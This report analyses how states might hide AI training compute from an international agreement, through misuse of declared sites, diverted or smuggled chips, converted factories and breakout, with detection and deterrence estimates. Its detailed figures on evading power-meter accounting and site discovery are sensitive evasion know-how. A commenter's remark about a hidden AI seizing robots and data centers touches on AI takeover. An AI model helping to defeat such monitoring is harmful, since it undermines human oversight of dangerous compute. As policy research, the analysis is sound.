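| Breakout | All the costs of hiding | Immediate discovery, and whatever the other parties do next |

### Secret work at a declared site

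A declared data center already has a building, electricity, cooling and working chips. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model there would avoid every facility penalty and could start at once. But it could use only as much of the site's capacity as inspectors might overlook.

Baker and colleagues propose to limit that amount through compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The site reports the work its chips have done. Inspectors rerun parts of that work on separate, secured computers to check the reports. They also use sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computation the chips performed in total. If the reported work adds up to less than the total, the site has done work it did not report.

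Two other technical methods would examine the work more directly. Security features inside the chips could record what they run, and devices attached to the network could check the data that passes between chips. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies would provide further checks without new equipment.

States would also want to protect their models and data from the inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that each site hand over short codes calculated from its data and programs. The codes reveal nothing by themselves, but they would let inspectors detect any later attempt to substitute different data. Inspectors would then run their tests in a neutral data center that the parties had built and secured together, where neither side could see the other's secrets.

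### How well the checks might work

Neither research group thinks these checks are ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that, without much more research, a determined state could get around the chip, network and sensor checks. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread.

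Misuse of declared sites would therefore be easiest in an agreement's first years. In the middle case estimated earlier, a new underground site begun then would take about three years to open, and checks at declared sites might be much better by that time. A state in a hurry has good reason to use the sites it already has rather than build a new one.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, because inspectors who cannot tell what a machine is doing can insist that it stay off. Confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than confirming what it computes. Their view differs from that of Harack and colleagues largely because of what the agreement permits. Misuse is hard if the agreement shuts down most AI chips, but if it lets large data centers go on serving customers and training permitted models, inspectors have to distinguish lawful from forbidden work on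 the same machines.

The required accuracy also depends on the compute threshold. Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents at declared sites, running at 40% utilization and performing about 1.2 x 10^28 operations a year. If the accounts could be wrong by 1% without anyone noticing, the state could hide a run of 1.2 x 10^26 operations, over a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations by totals alone, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.008%.

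Power meters probably can't support accounts that precise. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and they designed their system for thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 6 x 10^24 operations, so even the smallest jobs they aim to catch are several times the MIRI limit. Chip features and network devices might detect smaller jobs because they examine the work itself. Compute accounting alone is better suited to thresholds of 10^26 or 10^27 operations.

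### Removing chips from a declared site

Chips removed from a declared site are no longer subject to its checks, but the state needs somewhere else to run them. If a state removed 1% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have 200,000, as many as the largest AI data center had in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 100 days, they could perform about 7 x 10^26 operations, more than Grok 4's training run used.

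At 1.4 kW each, 200,000 H100s would need 280 MW. This is nearly twice the top of the 10 to 150 MW range estimated earlier for a single hidden site, so the state would need at least two very large hidden sites or 28 of 10 MW each. Nvidia's B300 would lower the requirement to about 170 MW. With either chip, the state would again face the penalties for digging, cooling, power and delay. It would also have to finish the hidden sites before moving the chips, or the chips would sit idle while inspectors looked for them. The state would save little money, since its declared sites would lose whatever hardware the hidden ones gained.

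H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 200,000 of them would fill 25,000 servers. Inspectors who counted the equipment would notice a loss of that size but would have much more trouble noticing a small one. Eighty H100s, or ten servers, could reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations in a year while drawing only about 110 kW. An agreement with a limit that low would have to account for individual chips.

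A count can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. *Bloomberg* reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia had not checked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers have brought into China, and it allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went there.

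### Chips that a state never declares

A state could also withhold chips from its first declaration. These chips would never enter the inspectors' count, so nobody could notice them missing from a declared site. Evidence would have to come from sales records, customs data, informants or the hidden site itself.

Koopmanschap and Barten see this mainly as a problem at the start of an agreement. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the undeclared stock cannot grow, and it becomes less useful as its chips fail and age. But inspectors would first need a reliable estimate of how many chips each state already had.

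The best public accounts of who bought the world's AI chips come from Epoch AI, which uses company reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The Chinese share is 5.5% of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The total has grown a great deal since then. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it would exceed 50 million by the end of 2026, and 1% of it would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

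### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's ownership figures for China exclude chips smuggled in despite American export controls. In April 2026, it estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, though both relied on some of the same news reports.

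The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the chips leaving legitimate supply chains, but thought the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range that largely overlaps Epoch AI's.

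Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Documents that name individual chips show far less. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

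### What gaps in the accounts show

An untraced chip is usually an ordinary chip whose owner Epoch AI has not identified, and that owner is not necessarily hiding it. Epoch AI's category of "other" owners includes small cloud companies, government-backed projects, national laboratories and businesses that run their own AI systems. The largest of the newer cloud companies, CoreWeave, had 850 MW of data centers in operation, and Epoch AI says there are at least dozens more such companies.

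Some gaps in chip counts come from bookkeeping errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of many of Oracle's chips, which had been listed under both Oracle and "other". The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for worldwide.

Delivery times also create gaps, because Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker records the sale, which can be weeks or months before the chip is in use. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of chips made for Google. If these took a month to install, nearly 700,000 would be sold but not yet in use at any time. An inspector who compared sales with working chips would find a gap larger than the central estimate for smuggling, even if every chip reached its proper owner.

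The chips smuggled into China are not evidence of a large hidden cluster. Reports on the gray market describe many sellers and orders of a few hundred to a few thousand chips. Reselling them is legal in China, and the buyers are often businesses that hide their purchases from American officials but have no particular reason to hide their data centers from satellites. A government that wanted to use the chips in a covert program would have to collect them from many owners or connect them where they are.

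But the gaps would make a false declaration hard to disprove. China could declare anywhere from 300,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents and stay within Epoch AI's range. The difference of 1.3 million would fill about 19 of the 100 MW reference sites. Intelligence agencies may have a narrower range, but it would have to be several times narrower for them to notice that a single reference site's chips were missing.

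Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is more reliable for a private group than for a government, because a government could also order companies to hand over chips with well-known owners and then leave those chips out of its declaration. Epoch AI's accounts show who bought a chip, but not where it is or what it is used for. An upper bound for a government would therefore have to include all the chips within its reach, although the lack of places to run them would keep any real cluster much smaller.

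### Converting a factory

Removed or undeclared chips could go to a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made this argument in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave the example of a Chinese aluminum mill that he believed used more than 5 GW. He doubted that outsiders could tell if the mill switched from making aluminum to running AI chips, because China could open other mills to replace the lost metal. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Chinese AI would then have to be controlled through chips, and Dylan Patel replied that neither power nor data centers hold China back.

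The argument is strong on electricity. A mill already has power lines, a substation and a history of heavy electricity use, so a covert program would not need its own power plant. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 13.5 megawatt-hours, so freeing 100 MW would cut a mill's output by about 65,000 tonnes a year. At an assumed price of $2,600 a tonne, the lost sales would total about $170 million a year, or 6% of the price of the reference site, and lower spending on raw materials would offset some of that loss.

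A cluster's size would matter less at such a mill than at most hidden sites. Parshall assumes that a factory can mask a cluster if the factory uses five times as much power, so a 5 GW mill could mask a 1 GW cluster. But very few factories are that large, so an agreement that let inspectors visit them all would remove much of the advantage.

Conversion also doesn't solve the cooling problem. A smelter loses heat directly from equipment at more than 900°C, while chips have to stay far cooler and need pumps, fans or chillers, some of which would stand outdoors. Older sites can also be inefficient. Dylan Patel mentions a former cryptocurrency mine with 300 MW of generation that would deliver only 180 to 200 MW to its chips, because its PUE would be 1.5 to 1.6. It would run about 24% to 29% fewer chips than a specialized AI data center with the same power and the average PUE of 1.14.

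An ordinary factory would not have enough electricity either, which is why xAI had to bring generators to the old appliance factory that houses its first Colossus cluster. Only a factory in an energy-intensive industry would already have enough.

Patel was answering an interview question and did not estimate the chance of detection. Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry and took part in the same interview, replied that gathering so many chips in one place would attract attention and perhaps sabotage. Patel's argument weakens the premise that a state cannot power a large hidden cluster, but it does not show that the cluster would stay secret. It also makes the chip accounts more important, because a mill can supply everything except the chips.

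### Breakout

A state that leaves the agreement openly gives up secrecy from the first day but has no concealment penalty. It can use every declared chip at full speed, in buildings that already have power and cooling, and connect its sites with as much cable as it likes.

North Korea did this with nuclear material. It expelled international inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel that the inspectors had been monitoring. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

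Breakout with AI chips could be much faster. A million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations in about 42 minutes and 10^27 in a month. Matching the largest run of late 2026, at 4 to 5 x 10^27 operations, would take roughly four to five months. The other parties would have months to respond to an attempt to reach the frontier, but no time to prevent a small breach.

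The advantage would be very uneven. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If both countries abandoned an agreement on the same day, the United States would start with about seven times as much compute as China. China might therefore gain less from breakout than from a covert program that the United States did not try to match. The United States would have less need to hide anything.

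Inspections at declared sites do little to prevent breakout, because the state can send the inspectors home. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort at a monitored site, but in a breakout the state breaking the agreement controls the power switch. Four of the eight proposals they compared include kill switches, which could disable chips remotely. Others would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a new license. Either mechanism could slow a breakout if it worked against a state that physically possessed the chips, but any design that required new chip features would take years to cover most of the world's chips.

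Without such controls, the main deterrent is how the other parties would respond during those months. They could resume their own training, impose sanctions or attack the data centers, whose locations they would already know. A hidden site would be harder to attack, so a state planning to break out might still want one for its most important chips.

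## Estimates of the total compute a covert program could field

Few researchers have tried to combine the limits on chips, power, secrecy and time into one estimate of a covert program's compute. The most detailed attempt is a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), which estimates how much compute China could keep out of a deal with the United States. *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a proposal for a slow, shared rise in compute, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries move their AI chips into data centers that both can audit. This delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from about 2030 to 2040.

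### What the estimate measures

The supplement gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5%. The co-author expects a similar figure for a secret American project but says the team has studied that case less closely.

The range holds only if China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and the United States also carries out Plan A's policies competently. China counts as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American officials strongly suspect one. The range describes the compute China could acquire, and China may not be able to find places to run all of it.

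The share is small because, according to Plan A, the two governments could trace nearly all existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to the rest. He adds that new chips come from a few factories, where auditors could track them from the start. Alexander writes that tracing would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is three times the supplement's median and just above the top of its range, so it is close to a worst case.

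One author says a covert project of the size in the scenario would very likely be discovered eventually, but that the team is less sure. The team is more confident about 2040, because it expects lie detectors and better monitoring of AI chips to have ruled out any covert project by then.

### From a share to a number of chips

The number of chips in a given share depends heavily on when the agreement begins. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, four times the roughly 50 million that probably exist now.

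| World total when the deal begins | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million (about the end of 2026) | 50,000 | 250,000 | 700,000 |
| 200 million (the scenario's figure for early 2029) | 200,000 | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| 300 million | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 4.2 million |

A reader of the supplement cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 0.5% of 300 million. The two medians agree if the deal begins around mid-2029, when the world total could have grown by half. An author replied that the 1.5 million does not account for detection. It is therefore an estimate of how much compute China could obtain, and the amount it could expect to keep running for years would be lower.

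In the storyline where China cheats, the assumed figure is smaller, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25% of 200 million, or half the median share. This is well within the range but is not the team's central estimate.

The table also shows that letting compute grow before or during an agreement makes inspection harder. To keep a hidden stock below 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.8% of the chips if the world had 50 million, and 99.95% if it had 200 million. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges this problem.

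### Why the authors expect it to take more than a decade

The authors worry most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes very fast. Alexander reports their estimate that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach one.

In the scenario, the deal takes full effect in early 2030, and without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The covert project seems to need until about 2044 to reach it. One reader found this hard to believe and asked why a year of work should take so long, especially when Plan A would make nearly all new methods public.

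The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise go to AI research and development, which is 200 times the covert project's 500,000. If research speed were proportional to compute, the covert project would take 200 years to do one year of that research.

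The scenario's 14 years is much shorter. It is about the square root of 200, which would fit a rule that a project with a hundredth of the compute works a tenth as fast. That rule is only a rough fit to one result, and the scenario also allows for methods that leak, but it shows how much the answer could depend on the project's size. Under this rule, the same work would take 10 years with 1 million H100-equivalents, about 8 with 1.5 million, and about 6 with 2.8 million. A project at the supplement's median could then finish in 2038 to 2040, no later than the monitored developers in the scenario. Alexander applies the estimate of more than a decade to a project with 1.5% of world compute, which would need only about six years by this rule.

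A covert project can also copy published methods and try to steal model weights, the internal numbers of a trained model, which would save it the compute that went into training. Plan A is therefore designed to get most of its progress from larger amounts of compute, which inspectors can guard, and to hold back improvements in methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress would reach a covert project under three publication policies, assuming that methods and training compute each contribute half.

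| Policy | Methods that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all methods and code | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Let isolated auditors see them and publish summaries | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Isolate the auditors almost completely | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The original table labels the first column of figures as the share of methods *defended*, but the totals work only if the column shows the share that leaks. Publishing everything, as Plan A recommends, gives a covert project more than five times as much help as strict secrecy. Plan A accepts this because open research would let outsiders check whether AI systems are safe.

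### Is half a million chips a small number?

A share of 0.25% or 0.5% is still a lot of compute. 1.5 million H100-equivalents is as much as Colossus 2 has today, and the scenario's 500,000 would be a third of that. One reader pointed out that a human brain might need only about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a single H100. On that assumption, the median project could run more than a million brain-sized minds, or fewer at many times human speed.

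Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write a program that uses a chip as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons. But if the necessary methods existed, a hidden stock of compute could be enough to do something dangerous even if it were tiny compared with the rest of the world's.

The estimates in this section mostly compare a covert program with the rest of the world. One author thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have hundreds of times more compute and increasingly capable AI. The same author worries more about such a project under a complete shutdown of AI development. By 2040, the project might have made methods 10 to 100 times more efficient while the rest of the world made no progress, and be a few years from automating AI research. The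 author does not think the comparison is obvious either way.

A commenter who favors dismantling the chip industry replied that a larger economy of robots and data centers also gives a hidden AI more to seize. Without them, the covert project would have to build its own factories and drones, which other governments would probably see and bomb.

### What if methods become far more efficient?

The most serious objection to the ten-year figure came from a commenter who argued that researchers will probably discover a learning method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and that restricting large data centers would then achieve little. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do for nuclear weapons.

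The scenario tries to slow research on methods through regulation and mandatory publication, which weakens the incentive to race. But according to a commenter who quoted a podcast interview, one of its authors has since agreed that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation. An author replied that restricting what researchers may tell one another would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter noted that if the American and Chinese governments kept research secret together by placing officials in each other's laboratories, both would learn of a breakthrough and either could use it at a hidden site.

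How much a covert program could do with its compute depends heavily on how far regulation slows the improvement of methods. One critic doubted that regulation could slow it by more than a factor of two, since an American regulator with 200 employees might have to judge whether an innocuous paper from an Indian company had made AI more capable, while also handling unrelated complaints. At half the historical pace, the compute needed for a given ability would fall threefold every two years, or about 240-fold in ten years. After a decade, 500,000 H100-equivalents could then do as much as 120 million could at the start. That is slightly more than all the compute used for AI research in the scenario when superintelligence was supposedly a year away.

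The covert project may do worse than this. A commenter who agreed with the paper estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute for experiments, which a hidden project would lack. But the project would not have to make the discoveries itself if the rest of the world published them.

One commenter expected hardware and software each to improve 100-fold to 1,000-fold per decade, so a system that costs $1 billion to train might cost $1 million to $10 million in five years. Cheaper hardware would help new cheaters, such as small groups that could not afford a large cluster before, more than a project that already had its chips. Alexander calls the falling cost of training a reason to finish the plan within a few decades, because inspectors could no longer enforce any deal once ordinary university computers could train a dangerous AI.

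### Competent enforcement and worn-out chips

The diversion estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% assumes that the United States prevents diversion much better than it has so far. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about 1.4% to 8% of the world total at that time, so the low end of the smuggling range is about the same share as the high end of the diversion range.

The two are not quite comparable, because a state would first have to gather the smuggled chips from their many buyers. The old stock will also become a smaller share of the total. Even if every chip still worked, Epoch AI's median of 660,000 would be only 0.3% of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario. But if smuggling kept pace with the growth in world compute, the supplement's range would be too low unless American investigators traced most of the smuggled chips before the deal.

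Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound is about a million unaccounted-for chips, or 5% of the 20.2 million they start from. That share is ten times the supplement's median of 0.5%, but the absolute numbers happen to agree, since 0.5% of the supplement's 200 million chips is also a million. The shares differ largely because Koopmanschap and Barten ask what outsiders can trace today with public records, while the AI Futures Project asks what would remain hidden after a well-run effort by a government with auditors and spies. Neither figure measures how well enforcement would work in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that governments successfully implement their measures, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other.

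The project's chips might not last as long as the plan requires. A commenter suggested that most AI chips break after about five years and did not recall the supplement addressing this. If half of the remaining chips failed every five years and the project could not replace them, a quarter would be left after ten years, and the project's compute would have averaged 54% of its original level over that decade. The same commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and doubted that either government would start one if both were frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that each side could still gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the deal allows.

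The members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives its co-author's estimate of around a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to respond. A colleague estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal itself will break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

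### Running the formula on 500,000 H100-equivalents

At 40% utilization, 500,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 1.7 x 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than three times as many as Grok 4's training run used. They would need eight to ten months to match the largest run of late 2026. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an open American national project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents, 54 times as many.

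The state would also need somewhere to run the chips, and the power they draw depends on their age. The table assumes that each 10 MW site has an independent 5% chance of discovery.

| Hardware | Power for 500,000 H100-equivalents | Sites of 150 MW | Sites of 10 MW | Chance that others find at least one 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 MW | 5 | 70 | 97% |
| Nvidia B300 | 430 MW | 3 | 43 | 89% |
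| Mix projected for Google Omaha in late 2028 | 250 MW | 2 | 25 | 72% |
| Chips three years newer than the B300 | 105 MW | 1 | 11 | 43% |

The Omaha row uses Epoch AI's projection for that site, plus cooling and losses. A state that diverted chips in 2028 or 2029 would probably have hardware that falls between those in the last two rows. The scenario's covert project could therefore fit at one or two very large hidden sites, whereas the same computing power in H100s would need at least five.

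Each row of the next table changes one input from the starting case to show how much it affects the result. The starting case is a program with 500,000 H100-equivalents of the newest hardware above, 150 MW of hidden power and 40% utilization, which runs for two years out of three. It performs 1.2 x 10^28 operations.

| Input | Range | Operations | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden power | 10–150 MW | 1.2 x 10^27 – 1.2 x 10^28 | 10 |
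| Hardware | H100s – chips three years newer than the B300 | 2.6 x 10^27 – 1.2 x 10^28 | 5 |
| Chips held | 200,000–2.8 million H100-equivalents | 5.0 x 10^27 – 1.8 x 10^28 | 3.6 |
| Operating time | 1–3 years | 6.2 x 10^27 – 1.9 x 10^28 | 3 |
| Utilization | 22–50% | 6.9 x 10^27 – 1.6 x 10^28 | 2.3 |
| PUE | 1.14–1.4 | 1.2 x 10^28 | 1 |

The amount of hidden power affects the estimate most. The number of chips, which the supplement's range describes, has a smaller effect because 150 MW can run only about 710,000 H100-equivalents, however many the state holds. PUE has no effect because the site has more power than it needs.

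If a state could hide several large sites, power would no longer limit the program, and the number of chips would become the input with the largest effect on the result. The supplement's range for chips would change the result by a factor of 14. At the top of that range, the program would have 2.8 million H100-equivalents and need about 590 MW, or four sites of 150 MW. It would perform 7 x 10^28 operations in two years, about 15 times the largest run of late 2026.

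## Whether the penalties deter great powers or only smaller states

Deterrence works when a state concludes that cheating would leave it worse off than complying. For a covert AI program, that happens when:

chance of exposure x loss from exposure + concealment penalty > chance of success x value of success

The penalty here is the extra money that hiding costs, which the state pays whether or not others find the site. If the program succeeds whenever it stays hidden, the two chances add up to 100%. The lowest chance of exposure that would deter the state is then:

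(value of success − concealment penalty) ÷ (value of success + loss from exposure)

With no penalty, this is the inspection rule that Parshall uses.

### Money and capability

Suppose a rich state values success at $500 billion and would lose the same amount if exposed, while for a poor state both figures are $10 billion. Digging, cooling and off-grid power would add roughly $250 million to $750 million to the price of the 100 MW reference site, so a penalty of $1 billion is slightly high and one of $5 billion is extreme.

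| What hiding costs the state | Chance of exposure that deters the rich state | Chance that deters the poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 49.9% | 45% |
| $5 billion | 49.5% | 25% |
| $1 billion and 80% of the value of success | 16.5% | 8% |

Extra cost hardly affects the rich state's decision, but an added $5 billion halves the level of risk the poor state will accept. A loss of capability deters both, because a program that starts late or has little compute is worth less to any state that wants to do more than exceed a low limit.

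A poor state may also be unable to afford a hidden site. The reference site would cost about $3 billion even if nobody hid it. That is 10% of annual output in a $30 billion economy, roughly the size of North Korea's, but only 0.01% in a $30 trillion economy like that of the United States.

A large enough prize can outweigh even a severe loss of capability. If the rich state valued success at $5 trillion, it would accept a 91% chance of exposure, or 67% if hiding removed four fifths of that value. Nobody knows how much a real government values success. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) as a top priority for China's Communist Party. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their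 American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the cheater, from deterrence by denial, which makes cheating likely to fail. A loss of capability is a form of denial and requires no threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes denial as often more stable and less likely to cause escalation, but too weak if it only delays a highly motivated state.

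### Four kinds of state

The table compares the United States, China, a middle power such as Norway or South Korea, and a small isolated state such as North Korea. The entries are rough judgments, except for the chip shares of the two great powers.

| | United States | China | Middle power | Small isolated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips | About 72% | About 10% | Around 1% or less | Close to zero |
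| Tunneling and power industries | Strong, and makes its own turbines | Strong, with plenty of spare power | Often good, but may import turbines | Experienced diggers, little spare power |
| Ability to keep a secret | Weak | Strong | Usually weak | Very strong |
| Exposure to retaliation | Low | Moderate | High | Few sanctions left to fear, but others may attack |
| Tightest limit on a covert program | Secrecy | Hidden power, then chips | Chips and dependence on allies | Chips |

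If the shares for the United States and China apply to the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that probably exist, the United States has about 36 million and China about 5 million. One percent of the American stock would be more than any single hidden site could run. The United States would find it harder than China to stop people from revealing hidden chips, because private companies own most of its chips and local critics photograph the companies' turbines from the air. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that China's laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. China's leading AI companies have close ties to the government, and its security services face few restrictions at home.

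China also has many places to hide a program. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. At least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in the buildout had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. China has secretly dug on the necessary scale before, for its 816 plant, although the plant never operated. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert Chinese program is about 250,000 H100-equivalents today, which would need about 215 MW with Nvidia's B300 and 350 MW with H100s. At a single site, China would therefore run out of power it could hide before it ran out of chips.

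A middle power may have excellent rock for underground sites and cheap electricity but control few chips. Microsoft, for example, would notice if chips disappeared from its site at Narvik in Norway. A middle power that lost access to foreign chips could not replace them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal, in which members would jointly restrict supplies of essential inputs to non-members. Such a rule would seriously threaten a middle power but would matter much less to a state that already depends on smugglers.

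An isolated state could not train a model near the frontier, but it might break a low limit on training compute. At the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, and smugglers would charge more. The chips would draw 1.4 MW and perform 10^24 operations in about a month, but would take 40 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

### Hidden nuclear sites

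Secret nuclear plants are the closest real-world test of whether states will accept the costs and risks of hiding a forbidden project. The times below run from the start of construction, and several are approximate.

| Site | Size | Time to exposure | How others learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | Nearly 1,000 centrifuges planned for the pilot plant, and 8,692 in the main plant by late 2009 | 1–2 years | An Iranian opposition group named it in 2002 | Inspections, a temporary halt, UN demands, sabotage and bombing |
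| Fordow, Iran | About 3,000 centrifuges planned | About 3 years | Foreign intelligence, then Iran's own declaration in 2009 | Inspections, conversion under the 2015 nuclear deal, and bombing |
| Al Kibar, Syria | One reactor, about 25 MW of heat | About 6 years | Israeli and American intelligence, including photographs taken inside | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | 2,000 centrifuges, according to North Korea | About 1.5 years | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists in 2010 | No attack, and North Korea enlarged it |
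| Kangson, North Korea (suspected plant) | Unknown | About 15 years | Independent researchers identified it publicly in 2018 | No attack |

Iran hid its enrichment research for much longer than it hid the large construction project at Natanz, which exposed the program. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that the program had run secretly for more than 15 years when outsiders revealed the site. Iran had received its first centrifuge blueprints in 1987, but according to Critical Threats, it began building the pilot plant only in 2001.

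Fordow is the most useful case for AI because Iran built it inside a mountain. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that commercial satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The images did not reveal what the tunnels were for. Several governments gave the nuclear agency detailed information about the plant's design, and inspectors found that it matched what Iran had built.

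Iran declared Fordow on September 21, 2009, and Western leaders publicly accused it four days later, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspectors arrived a month later and found pipes, cables and mounting pads but no centrifuges. Iran had kept the plant secret for about three years, but did not plan to start it until 2011, about two years after declaring it. An underground AI site built on the middle-case timetable of 35 months would have to stay secret for about as long as Fordow did before it could open.

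Iran explained that its civil defense organization was preparing protected sites for many agencies because of threats of attack, and had assigned one of them to the nuclear program. A state that buried an AI cluster could offer the same explanation. But the IAEA wrote that Iran's declaration of the site reduced its confidence that Iran had no other hidden facilities, so the discovery of one site brought more scrutiny to the whole country.

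The mountain did not protect Fordow. In June 2025, six American B-2 bombers dropped twelve heavy bunker-busting bombs on it, according to *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but the IAEA still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

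Governments can also know where a site is without knowing what is in it. Iran has never admitted inspectors to an underground complex called Pickaxe Mountain, according to Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026). In September, the head of the IAEA said satellite images showed movement around it, but Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) adds that inspectors do not know what is happening inside. That month, Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reported that a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test weapons that might reach deeper than the bombs dropped on Fordow.

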